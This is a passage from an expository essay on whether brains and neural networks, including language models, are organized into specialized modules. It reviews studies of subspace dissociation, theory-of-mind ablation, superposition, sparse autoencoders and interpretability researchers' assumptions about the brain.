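For networks that process images or text, Saha and colleagues trained the maps on pairs of examples that match in one respect and differ in another. To separate content from style, they used pictures of the same scene in different artistic styles and pictures of different scenes in the same style. They tested the maps on 10,000 new pictures (100 scenes, each in 100 styles) and found each picture's nearest neighbours in both subspaces.

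In an image-recognition network called Swin-Base, no choice of units separated content from style. With a general linear map, neighbours in the style subspace included 16.1 times as many pictures in the same style as neighbours in the content subspace. Neighbours in the content subspace included 5.3 times as many pictures of the same scene as those in the style subspace. With a rotation, these ratios were 7.2 and 2.6. Most other types of network gave similar results, but in the well-known ResNet family, none of the maps separated content and style well.

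The test for language models used sentences with the same meaning in different words, and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different meanings. The syntax subspace's advantage in finding a grammatical match is 0 if the two subspaces do equally well and 1 if the meaning subspace finds no grammatical matches. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, this advantage was 0.33 when the researchers chose units, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a general linear map. The meaning subspace's advantage in finding a sentence with the same meaning was 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66, respectively.

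Fedorenko and colleagues have found no part of the human language network that handles only grammar or only word meanings. The results from language models raise the possibility that the two occupy separate subspaces of the same tissue. But the image and language tests used retrieval, so they show that a map can sort the information but leave open whether the network uses the two parts for different jobs. The abstract describes both cases as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but only the experiments on recurrent networks removed a subspace and measured what the network could still do. Saha and colleagues call such tests a natural next step for the other networks, and their finding that recurrent networks can do without highly informative directions is a good reason to run them.

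### Could the method create the modules it finds?

Because a sufficiently flexible map might appear to separate almost any two functions, Saha and colleagues tried to produce dissociations where there should be none. In the motion-and-colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01, compared with 0.26 for the real maps. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the score never rose above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

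They ran similar checks on images. Shuffling the content and style labels removed nearly all of the separation. The method also did not separate the content of a digit's picture from the digit's category, which is the correct result because the content determines the category.

The tasks with shared computation are the most convincing control, since shuffled labels leave a map with nothing to learn. Together, the checks make it unlikely that the dissociations in the recurrent networks are an artifact of the method. But the result applies only to some pairs of functions. Of the three pairs of tasks that the researchers took from Yang and colleagues' set, only the pair with no common computation showed a dissociation.

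A different objection to the retrieval results is that they may show little more than that style and content are both easy to read from the network. If one weighted sum of the network's units gives a picture's style and another gives its content, a general linear map can use the two sums as axes, which puts style and content in separate subspaces. Any two independent variables that a linear readout can recover cleanly will pass the test this way. The rotation is a stricter test because it also requires the two directions to be perpendicular, so its more moderate scores are better evidence of an orderly arrangement in the network.

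### Theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning

How modular a language model looks also depends on how researchers divide up its functions. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use the same units for theory of mind (working out what others believe, want or feel) and pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony). Across 48 models, those that did better on tests of one ability also tended to do better on tests of the other (correlation 0.68).

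The team then adapted localizers from brain imaging for 20 of the models. One of these contrasts stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated records. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and someone moves them while he is out. In another, a bus company changes its schedule, but the old printed copies are still in circulation. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first requires the reader to consider what somebody believes. The researchers set to zero the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1 percent of a model's units. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units whose activity hardly differed.

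Disabling the theory-of-mind units impaired both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning more than disabling the comparison units did. The difference was small and came mainly from three of the eight localizers. Performance on tests of grammar and simple inference did not clearly fall, but the data did not confirm the researchers' prediction that pragmatic reasoning would suffer more than these abilities. Disabling the theory-of-mind units also harmed the models' ability to keep track of objects in a text, so the shared units may do something more general than reasoning about minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for integration "suggestive".

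Their result does not contradict the four domains. People appear to use the theory-of-mind network for pragmatic reasoning too, so a model with brain-like divisions should use some of the same units for both. Han and colleagues did not include pragmatic reasoning among their social tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues do not claim that the models are organized like people, because nobody has tested their new stories on people in a brain scanner. The two teams also selected units differently. One used attribution patching, which estimates a unit's effect on the answer, and the other used a localizer, which does not.

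### Specialized neurons and separable subspaces

Han and colleagues found different neurons for different domains, while Saha and colleagues found functions that no choice of units could separate. Both can be right because the first study compared broad domains such as language and social reasoning, and the second compared grammar and word meaning, which are both part of the first study's language domain. A model could use mostly different top neurons for language and arithmetic but the same neurons for grammar and meaning, which would also fit what Fedorenko and colleagues report about the human brain.

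The two teams also used different standards. Han and colleagues looked at a small fraction of neurons, those at the top of a ranking, where a few specialists can produce a clear difference. For unit-level modularity, Saha and colleagues required a set of units whose removal disrupts one task much more than the other, so mixed units in the set count against it. A population of mostly mixed neurons with a few specialists could meet the first standard but not the second. Neither team checked for gaps between groups of neurons, as Posani and colleagues did in mice, so the specialists may be the extreme end of a continuum.

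### From networks to brains

Han and colleagues compare their result to convergent evolution, in which distantly related species such as bats and birds both develop wings. One explanation for specialization in the brain is that active neurons use a lot of energy, so involving only a few in each task saves energy. Nothing in the training of these language models penalizes activity, so pressure to save energy cannot be necessary for specialization to emerge. The researchers suggest instead, but did not test, that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other during processing and learning. The comparison to evolution is also imperfect because language models learn from text that people wrote, whereas bats and birds developed wings independently.

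A language model's neurons have no positions in physical space, so their specialization is not direct evidence for specialized brain regions, but it could still be useful for predictions about the brain. Han and colleagues propose measuring how much the neurons a model uses for a new task overlap with those it uses for other tasks. They would use this overlap to predict which human brain network the new task will engage, then check the prediction with fMRI.

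Saha and colleagues compared their subspaces with brain scans. When people looked at photographs, the style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content subspace better predicted activity in higher ones. When people read sentences, the meaning subspace predicted activity in the language areas better than the syntax subspace, but the model's full activity predicted it best. These comparisons show which information the brain areas and the models share, but not that the brain keeps this information in separate subspaces.

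The tanh networks are more useful for interpreting recordings from single neurons. They show that a population without specialized units can still support two computations that a researcher can disrupt separately, so the scarcity of distinct neuron groups in the mouse cortex does not rule out separate functions within the population. But separate subspaces in the same tissue could not explain why some patients lose language and can still do arithmetic, because ordinary brain damage cannot remove one subspace and spare another.

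The order in which a network learns its tasks may also affect how specialized its units become. Yang and colleagues found that units became more mixed when networks learned tasks one after another, with a technique that protected what they had already learned. These networks resembled Mante and colleagues' recordings from monkeys more closely than networks that learned all the tasks together. A language model is trained on grammar, arithmetic and stories about people side by side, while an adult animal has to learn new tasks without losing old ones. This difference alone might give language models more specialized neurons than the prefrontal cortex has.

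## Do interpretability researchers assume too tidy a brain?

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Those in mechanistic interpretability, who study a model's units and their connections, face many of the same problems as neuroscientists and often compare their networks with brains. If they imagine the brain as a set of separate parts with one job each, they may look for the wrong things in a network, or misinterpret a failure to find them.

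Interpretability researchers differ widely in what they say about the brain. Some treat brain modularity as an established fact and look for its counterpart in language models. Others use brain regions as a loose analogy or admit to knowing little neuroscience, and still others borrow the idea of mixed selectivity. A handful of papers and essays cannot show how common each attitude is, but each can be checked against the evidence about brains.

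### Papers that take a modular brain for granted

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) write that neuroscience suggests the human brain contains "highly specialized and decoupled function modules". Earlier researchers had found sets of neurons for different functions in language models, but these sets overlapped considerably. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that nobody had yet found the decoupled modules, and propose a method for finding them.

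The method records how strongly each neuron responds to each of many text samples. It then sorts both the neurons and the samples into a fixed number of modules, from 5 to 20 in the experiments. Every neuron must belong to exactly one module, and so must every sample. An algorithm reassigns them one at a time to maximize the average activation within modules multiplied by a balance score,

*B* = *K* ÷ Σ (1/*n*ᵢ*s*ᵢ),

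where *K* is the number of modules, and module *i* has *n*ᵢ neurons and *s*ᵢ samples. In three models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the method did better on this objective than standard clustering algorithms.

Assigning each neuron to only one module rules out overlap between modules in advance. The method could not assign each of the earlier two neurons, which respond to *m* + *c* and *m* − *c*, to both a motion module and a colour module. Yu and colleagues call the rule a simplification that identifies each neuron's primary function, and they say that later analysis can find other modules the neuron takes part in. But beating other clustering algorithms shows only that the method divides neurons up well, not that there are gaps between the groups, which Posani and colleagues tested for in mice.

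The balance score adds the assumption that modules are similar in size. If 100 neurons and 100 samples are split into two equal modules, *B* is 2,500. If one module has only 5 neurons and 5 samples, *B* falls to about 50, so the average activation would have to be 50 times higher for the algorithm to select this division. Specialized groups in the brain can be small. Only about 5 percent of the sites that Jacques and colleagues recorded responded preferentially to faces, and a method that gives equal sizes a higher score could easily merge such a group with its neighbours.

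The method also rests on too tidy a picture of the brain. Two of the three works that Yu and colleagues cite for this picture are reviews of brain networks, a field in which a module is a densely connected group of regions that need not be specialized. These groups are still connected to one another, so "decoupled" is too strong. The evidence for specialized face and language regions is much better, but even face regions influence each other's activity, and they contain cells that respond to places.

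Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, combine the same two meanings of "module". They write that the brain is "both modular and functionally specialized", with tightly connected groups of regions linked to tasks such as vision, language, memory and attention. To look for something similar in three versions of the Llama 2 language model, they removed weights to estimate how much each part contributed to performance on various sets of questions. They linked these parts to cognitive skills by listing the skills that each set requires.

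An algorithm then grouped the skills that depend on similar parts. These groups did not match standard categories such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The researchers then trained the models further, allowing only the parts linked to the relevant skills to change. The weights of these parts changed more than those of an equal number of randomly chosen parts, but accuracy did not clearly improve more. Training every part gave the highest accuracy.

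Bhandari and colleagues contrast this with the "highly localized" human brain and suggest that language models are more like the brains of birds and small mammals, whose parts they describe as more interdependent. But they measured only the models. The best evidence for localization in people is for a few functions, such as recognizing faces and understanding sentences. Memory and executive function are much broader categories, and a study that sorted human brain regions by them might also have found a poor match.

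The result is also less general than it appears, because the parts studied were large components of the model that could contain specialized neurons alongside others. Han and colleagues found mostly different top neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning, though they used newer models and a different method.

Another argument from brain modularity, made in online discussions of AI safety, is that brains are easier to interpret than today's AI models because their parts do fixed jobs in fixed places. One example is the substantia nigra, a midbrain structure that does much the same job in different people and even in different species. Proponents add that because nerve fibres cannot move far, a person could not hide fear from a scientist by shifting the activity to another part of the brain. Critics reply that more intelligent animals tend to have more cortex, which is less specialized.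 They also point out that most artificial networks have fixed wiring too, and learn only by changing the strengths of their connections.

This argument is more convincing for the midbrain than for the cortex, where early brain damage or even a blindfold can change what an area does. Findings from the twins with amygdala damage also suggest that fear may have more than one route through the brain. Some people who like the idea of a modular brain want engineers to build AI systems from separate parts with narrow channels between them, for example one part that predicts the world and another that evaluates outcomes. Such systems might be easier to understand whether or not the brain is modular.

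### Brain regions as an analogy

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, makes much weaker claims about the brain. In his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he explains why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's and admits, "I don't know anything much about actual neuroscience". He can record every unit's response to millions of stimuli, read the strength of every connection, and study the same network as his colleagues. He estimates that the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early visual layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have only about 1,000 distinct ones, because the network repeats each neuron at every position in an image.

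Olah can also start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly activates a chosen unit. Anything in the final image is there because it made the unit more active. He doubts that neuroscientists can learn as much by using an artificial network as a stand-in for a brain, since the image may contain things that excite the network but don't affect the real neuron. The same doubt applies to the search by Ratan Murty and colleagues for images that excite the fusiform face area. None of the advantages on Olah's list depends on a theory of how the brain is organized.

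Later that year, in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah compared the specialized components of artificial networks to brain regions, but advised readers to take such analogies "with a big grain of salt". He had once considered the link with neuroscience superficial, but changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things in artificial networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. These findings are some evidence that single units in the two systems can behave alike, but little evidence about whether the systems divide into similar regions.

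In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) returns to the question of whether artificial networks have large structures comparable to a heart or a brain region. His main evidence is from image networks in which some layers split into parallel branches. After training, similar neurons end up in the same branch, a grouping Olah calls "perhaps vaguely similar" to brain regions that seem dedicated to certain functions. The grouping appears only if engineers build in the branches, and it breaks down in later layers.

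In a small experiment, networks without branches showed the same organization in their connection strengths. Their neurons lay along several axes instead of falling into two groups, which is closer to the continuous dimensions Contier and colleagues used to describe the visual cortex than to a set of modules. The brain evidence therefore contradicts little in Olah's analogy.

Olah gave a keynote in 2026 at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. He asked the organizers not to post the talk online, but one attendee describes it from notes in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). By this account, Olah appealed to the audience for help understanding language models. He argued that language models are easier to study than the brain, so if researchers cannot understand them, they probably cannot understand the brain either.

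The attendee agreed with this and saw a parallel between the concepts Anthropic finds in its models and "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to a single person or idea. But the attendee thought Olah had misjudged an audience mainly interested in animals and their brains. A hostile question drew applause. Nothing in this one account suggests that Olah described the brain as a collection of modules.

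### Researchers who borrow the distributed picture

Some researchers in AI and neuroscience want interpretability to learn from the more recent, less tidy view of the brain. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend methods from neuroscience to people who study AI models. They write that brain-damage and fMRI studies "assume the brain is modular", citing Fodor. But Fodor's theory was mainly about mental systems, and Kanwisher regards localization as a tested hypothesis, not an assumption. He, Achterberg and colleagues also write that some brain regions seem "inherently multi-functional", so finding where a function is located is not enough.

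At the scale of neurons, He and colleagues describe mixed selectivity and polysemantic neurons as similar phenomena that the two fields value differently. Neuroscientists have emphasized that nonlinear mixing makes a population flexible, while interpretability researchers have mostly treated polysemantic neurons as an obstacle to understanding a model. He and colleagues think each field could use the other's approach. They are less cautious about double dissociations, which they take to suggest "a clear separation of function" between two regions, although Plaut's reading network is a counterexample.

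*Towards a Unified Interpretability of Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a forum post, describes both fields as moving from single neurons to abstract features and then to the geometry of whole populations. This fairly describes one line of neuroscience research, but it leaves out the study of specialized regions, which has continued alongside population work and produced strong evidence for face and language areas. Someone who knew only this history might conclude that neuroscientists had given up on specialization.

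AI researchers have had distributed representation as an alternative to one-neuron-one-concept codes for at least four decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed how many units can jointly represent a concept. Many AI researchers now explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, which differs from the mixed selectivity that neuroscientists describe in the prefrontal cortex.

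### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a meaningful property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, and the theory assumes that the network represents each feature as a direction in its activity space. Since a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, a network with two neurons can represent three features only if their directions overlap. It can spread them out evenly, 120 degrees apart:

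*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), *w*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

If the features have the values *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, the network's activity is *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃. The overlap between two directions is the sum of the products of their coordinates, which is −1/2 for every pair. To read a feature, a downstream unit can calculate the overlap between the activity and that feature's direction. For the first feature, the result is *f*₁ − *f*₂/2 − *f*₃/2, so the other two features interfere with the reading. A simple nonlinear step, setting negative readings to zero, removes some of this interference:

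| Features present (value 1) | Readings | Readings with negative values set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is present. When two are present, the right features still register, but at half their values. When all three are present, the neurons' activity is the same as when none are. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each one is usually absent. Both neurons are polysemantic, because the first responds to all three features and the second to two.

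A better decoder subtracts the smallest of the three original readings from each of them and multiplies the results by two-thirds. When two features are present, it recovers both values correctly from the same activity. No decoder can tell whether all three features are present or none are, because the activity is identical in both cases.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), organizes the theory by type of decoder. In theoretical models, a single linear decoder that can read every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. With methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activity, the required dimensions can grow roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

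### How superposition differs from mixed selectivity

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) write in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that superposition typically produces mixed selectivity. This is true if mixed selectivity broadly means that single neurons respond to several features. In the example above, however, each neuron adds up the features with fixed weights, so the mixing is linear. The mixing that Rigotti and colleagues found in monkeys is nonlinear, and it increases the number of dimensions instead of fitting features into fewer.

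The exclusive-or example from the prefrontal cortex had two variables, the tone *a* and the picture *b*, and a third neuron that responded to their product, *ab*. The table compares it with superposition and with the motion-and-colour neurons, which are neither in superposition nor nonlinear:

| Arrangement | Example | Variables | Dimensions | What a researcher gains by unmixing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
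| Rotated axes | *m* + *c* and *m* − *c* | 2 | 2 | One direction for each variable |
| Superposition | Three features 120 degrees apart | 3 | 2 | A list of features longer than the list of neurons |
| Nonlinear mixing | *a*, *b* and *ab* | 2 | 3 | The two variables, but without the dimension that makes exclusive-or readable |

A neuron that responds to several things could occur in any of these arrangements, so polysemantic neurons alone are not evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that perpendicular feature directions can make every neuron polysemantic if they do not line up with the neurons. They therefore define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and whether a decoder can recover the features.

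For the same reason, mixed selectivity in the brain is not evidence that the brain uses superposition. Researchers usually describe a task with a few variables and record from hundreds or thousands of neurons, so there are more than enough dimensions for the variables they test. An animal's brain may also represent thousands of things that the task leaves out, possibly in overlapping directions, but an experiment with a few conditions cannot show whether it does.

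Another difference is that Fusi and colleagues value nonlinear mixing for what it adds to a linear readout, whereas superposition often makes a linear readout worse. Suppose two features push a single neuron's activity in opposite directions. According to the superposition survey, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a decoder that can ignore negative values recovers both features almost perfectly if they are sparse enough.

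Olah also compares superposition with older ideas from neuroscience in *Distributed Representations* (2023). The note uses the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe's examples of how neurons might represent coloured shapes, which are traditionally placed on a spectrum from a local code to a highly distributed one. Anthropic's version of the note argues that the examples differ in two separate respects, superposition and composition. In a compositional code, one neuron might represent red and another squares, so the two together represent a red square. The distinction is useful because such a code is distributed across several neurons even though each neuron has a single meaning.

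### The search for single-meaning features

If a network is in superposition, its polysemantic neurons reflect a set of separate features, and it makes sense to look for them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate the first network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of these on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Each learned to reconstruct the layer's activity while a penalty kept most of the features at zero.

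The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at any one token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer's activity. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, though the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the researchers changed the activity of features, the model's output changed in ways that fitted their interpretations of those features. However, about 65 percent of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also say they have no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

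Nonlinear mixing gives less reason for a search like this. In the exclusive-or example, the *ab* neuron is not a weighted sum of tone and picture. Replacing the three neurons with a description of tone and picture alone would keep all the information about the stimulus, but a linear readout could no longer compute exclusive-or.

A defender of sparse autoencoders could call "loud tone with vivid picture" a feature in its own right, which would make *ab* a neuron with a single meaning. This works well for one combination, but six variables with ten values each have a million combinations. A list of that many features may be little simpler than a list of every situation the network can encounter, and it would hide the fact that only six variables are involved.

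The two fields' methods reflect this difference. Neuroscientists often reduce the activity of many neurons to a smaller number of underlying factors. He and colleagues describe this as in some ways the opposite of sparse autoencoders, which are used to find more concepts than the population has dimensions. Both methods can suit the same network if it computes many combinations of variables and then stores them in superposition.

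Interpretability researchers may therefore have kept a tidy picture at a smaller scale. They have largely abandoned the idea that each neuron has a single meaning, but many hope that each hidden feature has one. This hypothesis is more plausible for language models than decoupled modules are for the human brain, and researchers can test its predictions, though it is still an assumption. A sparse autoencoder may split one of the network's features into several and still score well on standard evaluations, according to the superposition survey.

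### Methods that do not depend on the brain

The best defence of interpretability researchers is that most of their methods don't depend on a theory of the brain. Templeton and colleagues base their search for features on the hypotheses that models represent concepts as directions and use superposition. Both hypotheses are about artificial networks, and neither would be less likely if neuroscientists proved that the cortex has no specialized regions.

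Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, make a related distinction. AI researchers want to know how a model's components contribute to its output, while neuroscientists who use the same model want to match its components to brain areas or to processes such as feedback. Kar and colleagues argue that the two kinds of research can proceed independently. AI researchers may understand well how a component contributes to the output even if it corresponds to nothing in the brain.

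This defence succeeds only if researchers have good tests for artificial networks, and some of the current tests are weak. The superposition survey describes an experiment with sparse autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a high score does not prove that a method has found the features the network uses. The survey grades claims by strength, from claims that a network's activity contains certain information to claims that explain how the network computes. To support claims near the top of this scale, researchers must change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues report similar calls for reproducible and falsifiable interpretability claims.

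Yu and colleagues can use this defence too. Their modules may help predict or edit a model even if their description of the brain is wrong. But that description affected their choice of method, because it gave them a reason to treat overlapping sets of neurons as a failure to find the real modules rather than as a finding about the model.

### Where a wrong picture would still mislead

A wrong picture of the brain can mislead researchers when they choose which units to study. A researcher who expects modules may force each neuron into a single group, while one who expects everything to be distributed may never test single neurons, and so miss specialists like those that Han and colleagues found. Saha and colleagues avoided both mistakes by comparing several kinds of unit in the same network, from sets of neurons to subspaces.

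Localizers borrowed from brain imaging carry a less obvious risk. In people, many other tests and evidence from brain damage support the language localizer, but none of this evidence transfers to a language model. A researcher who runs the same contrast between sentences and nonwords on the model and keeps the top 1 percent of units will always get a set of units, even if the model has no separate language system. He et al. rightly warn that a localizer finds only correlations.

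Olah gives an example of how easily researchers can seem to find a part they expect. An image network may have a layer with units for snouts, fur and eyes just before the layer that detects dog heads. A linear decoder can combine these units to predict accurately whether a picture contains a dog's head, so a researcher who expects a dog-head detector will appear to find one a layer too early. Olah therefore prefers to start with small parts and work up to larger structures. Researchers who use localizers on language models need a similar safeguard, such as tests on many unrelated tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran such tests and found that disabling "theory-of-mind" units also impaired object tracking.

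A tidy picture of the brain also affects how researchers interpret null results. Bhandari and colleagues found no advantage from training selected parts, and interpreted this as a difference between language models and people. It could equally mean that their categories were wrong, the parts were too large, or other parts could learn the same skills. Ablation has a similar problem, because artificial networks can sometimes compensate for a disabled component, as monkeys did for a silenced parietal area. Olah reasonably expects superposition to hide large structures in language models, but researchers could use this to excuse any failure to find them. They could test the idea by separating the features before checking whether related ones have stronger connections.

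Even a comparison of two networks can produce a misleading null result. Neuroscientists and AI researchers often measure similarity by checking whether two systems' activity patterns rise and fall together across the same stimuli. Liu and colleagues calculated that when two systems represent exactly the same *n* features but compress them along unrelated random directions into a much smaller number of neurons, *m*, their expected similarity is only about *m*/*n*. Two networks that each fit the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons this way would score about 0.1 on a scale where identical activity scores 1. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher if they compress them less.

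In simulations, the similarity rose almost to 1 when Liu and colleagues compared the recovered features instead of the raw activity, provided the features were sparse enough to recover. It also rose in real vision and language models, though the true features of those models are unknown. The calculation assumes that the features are uncorrelated and that each system compresses them linearly, and nobody has established either assumption for the brain. But the calculation gives researchers a reason not to treat low similarity between a language model and a brain region as proof that they represent different things.
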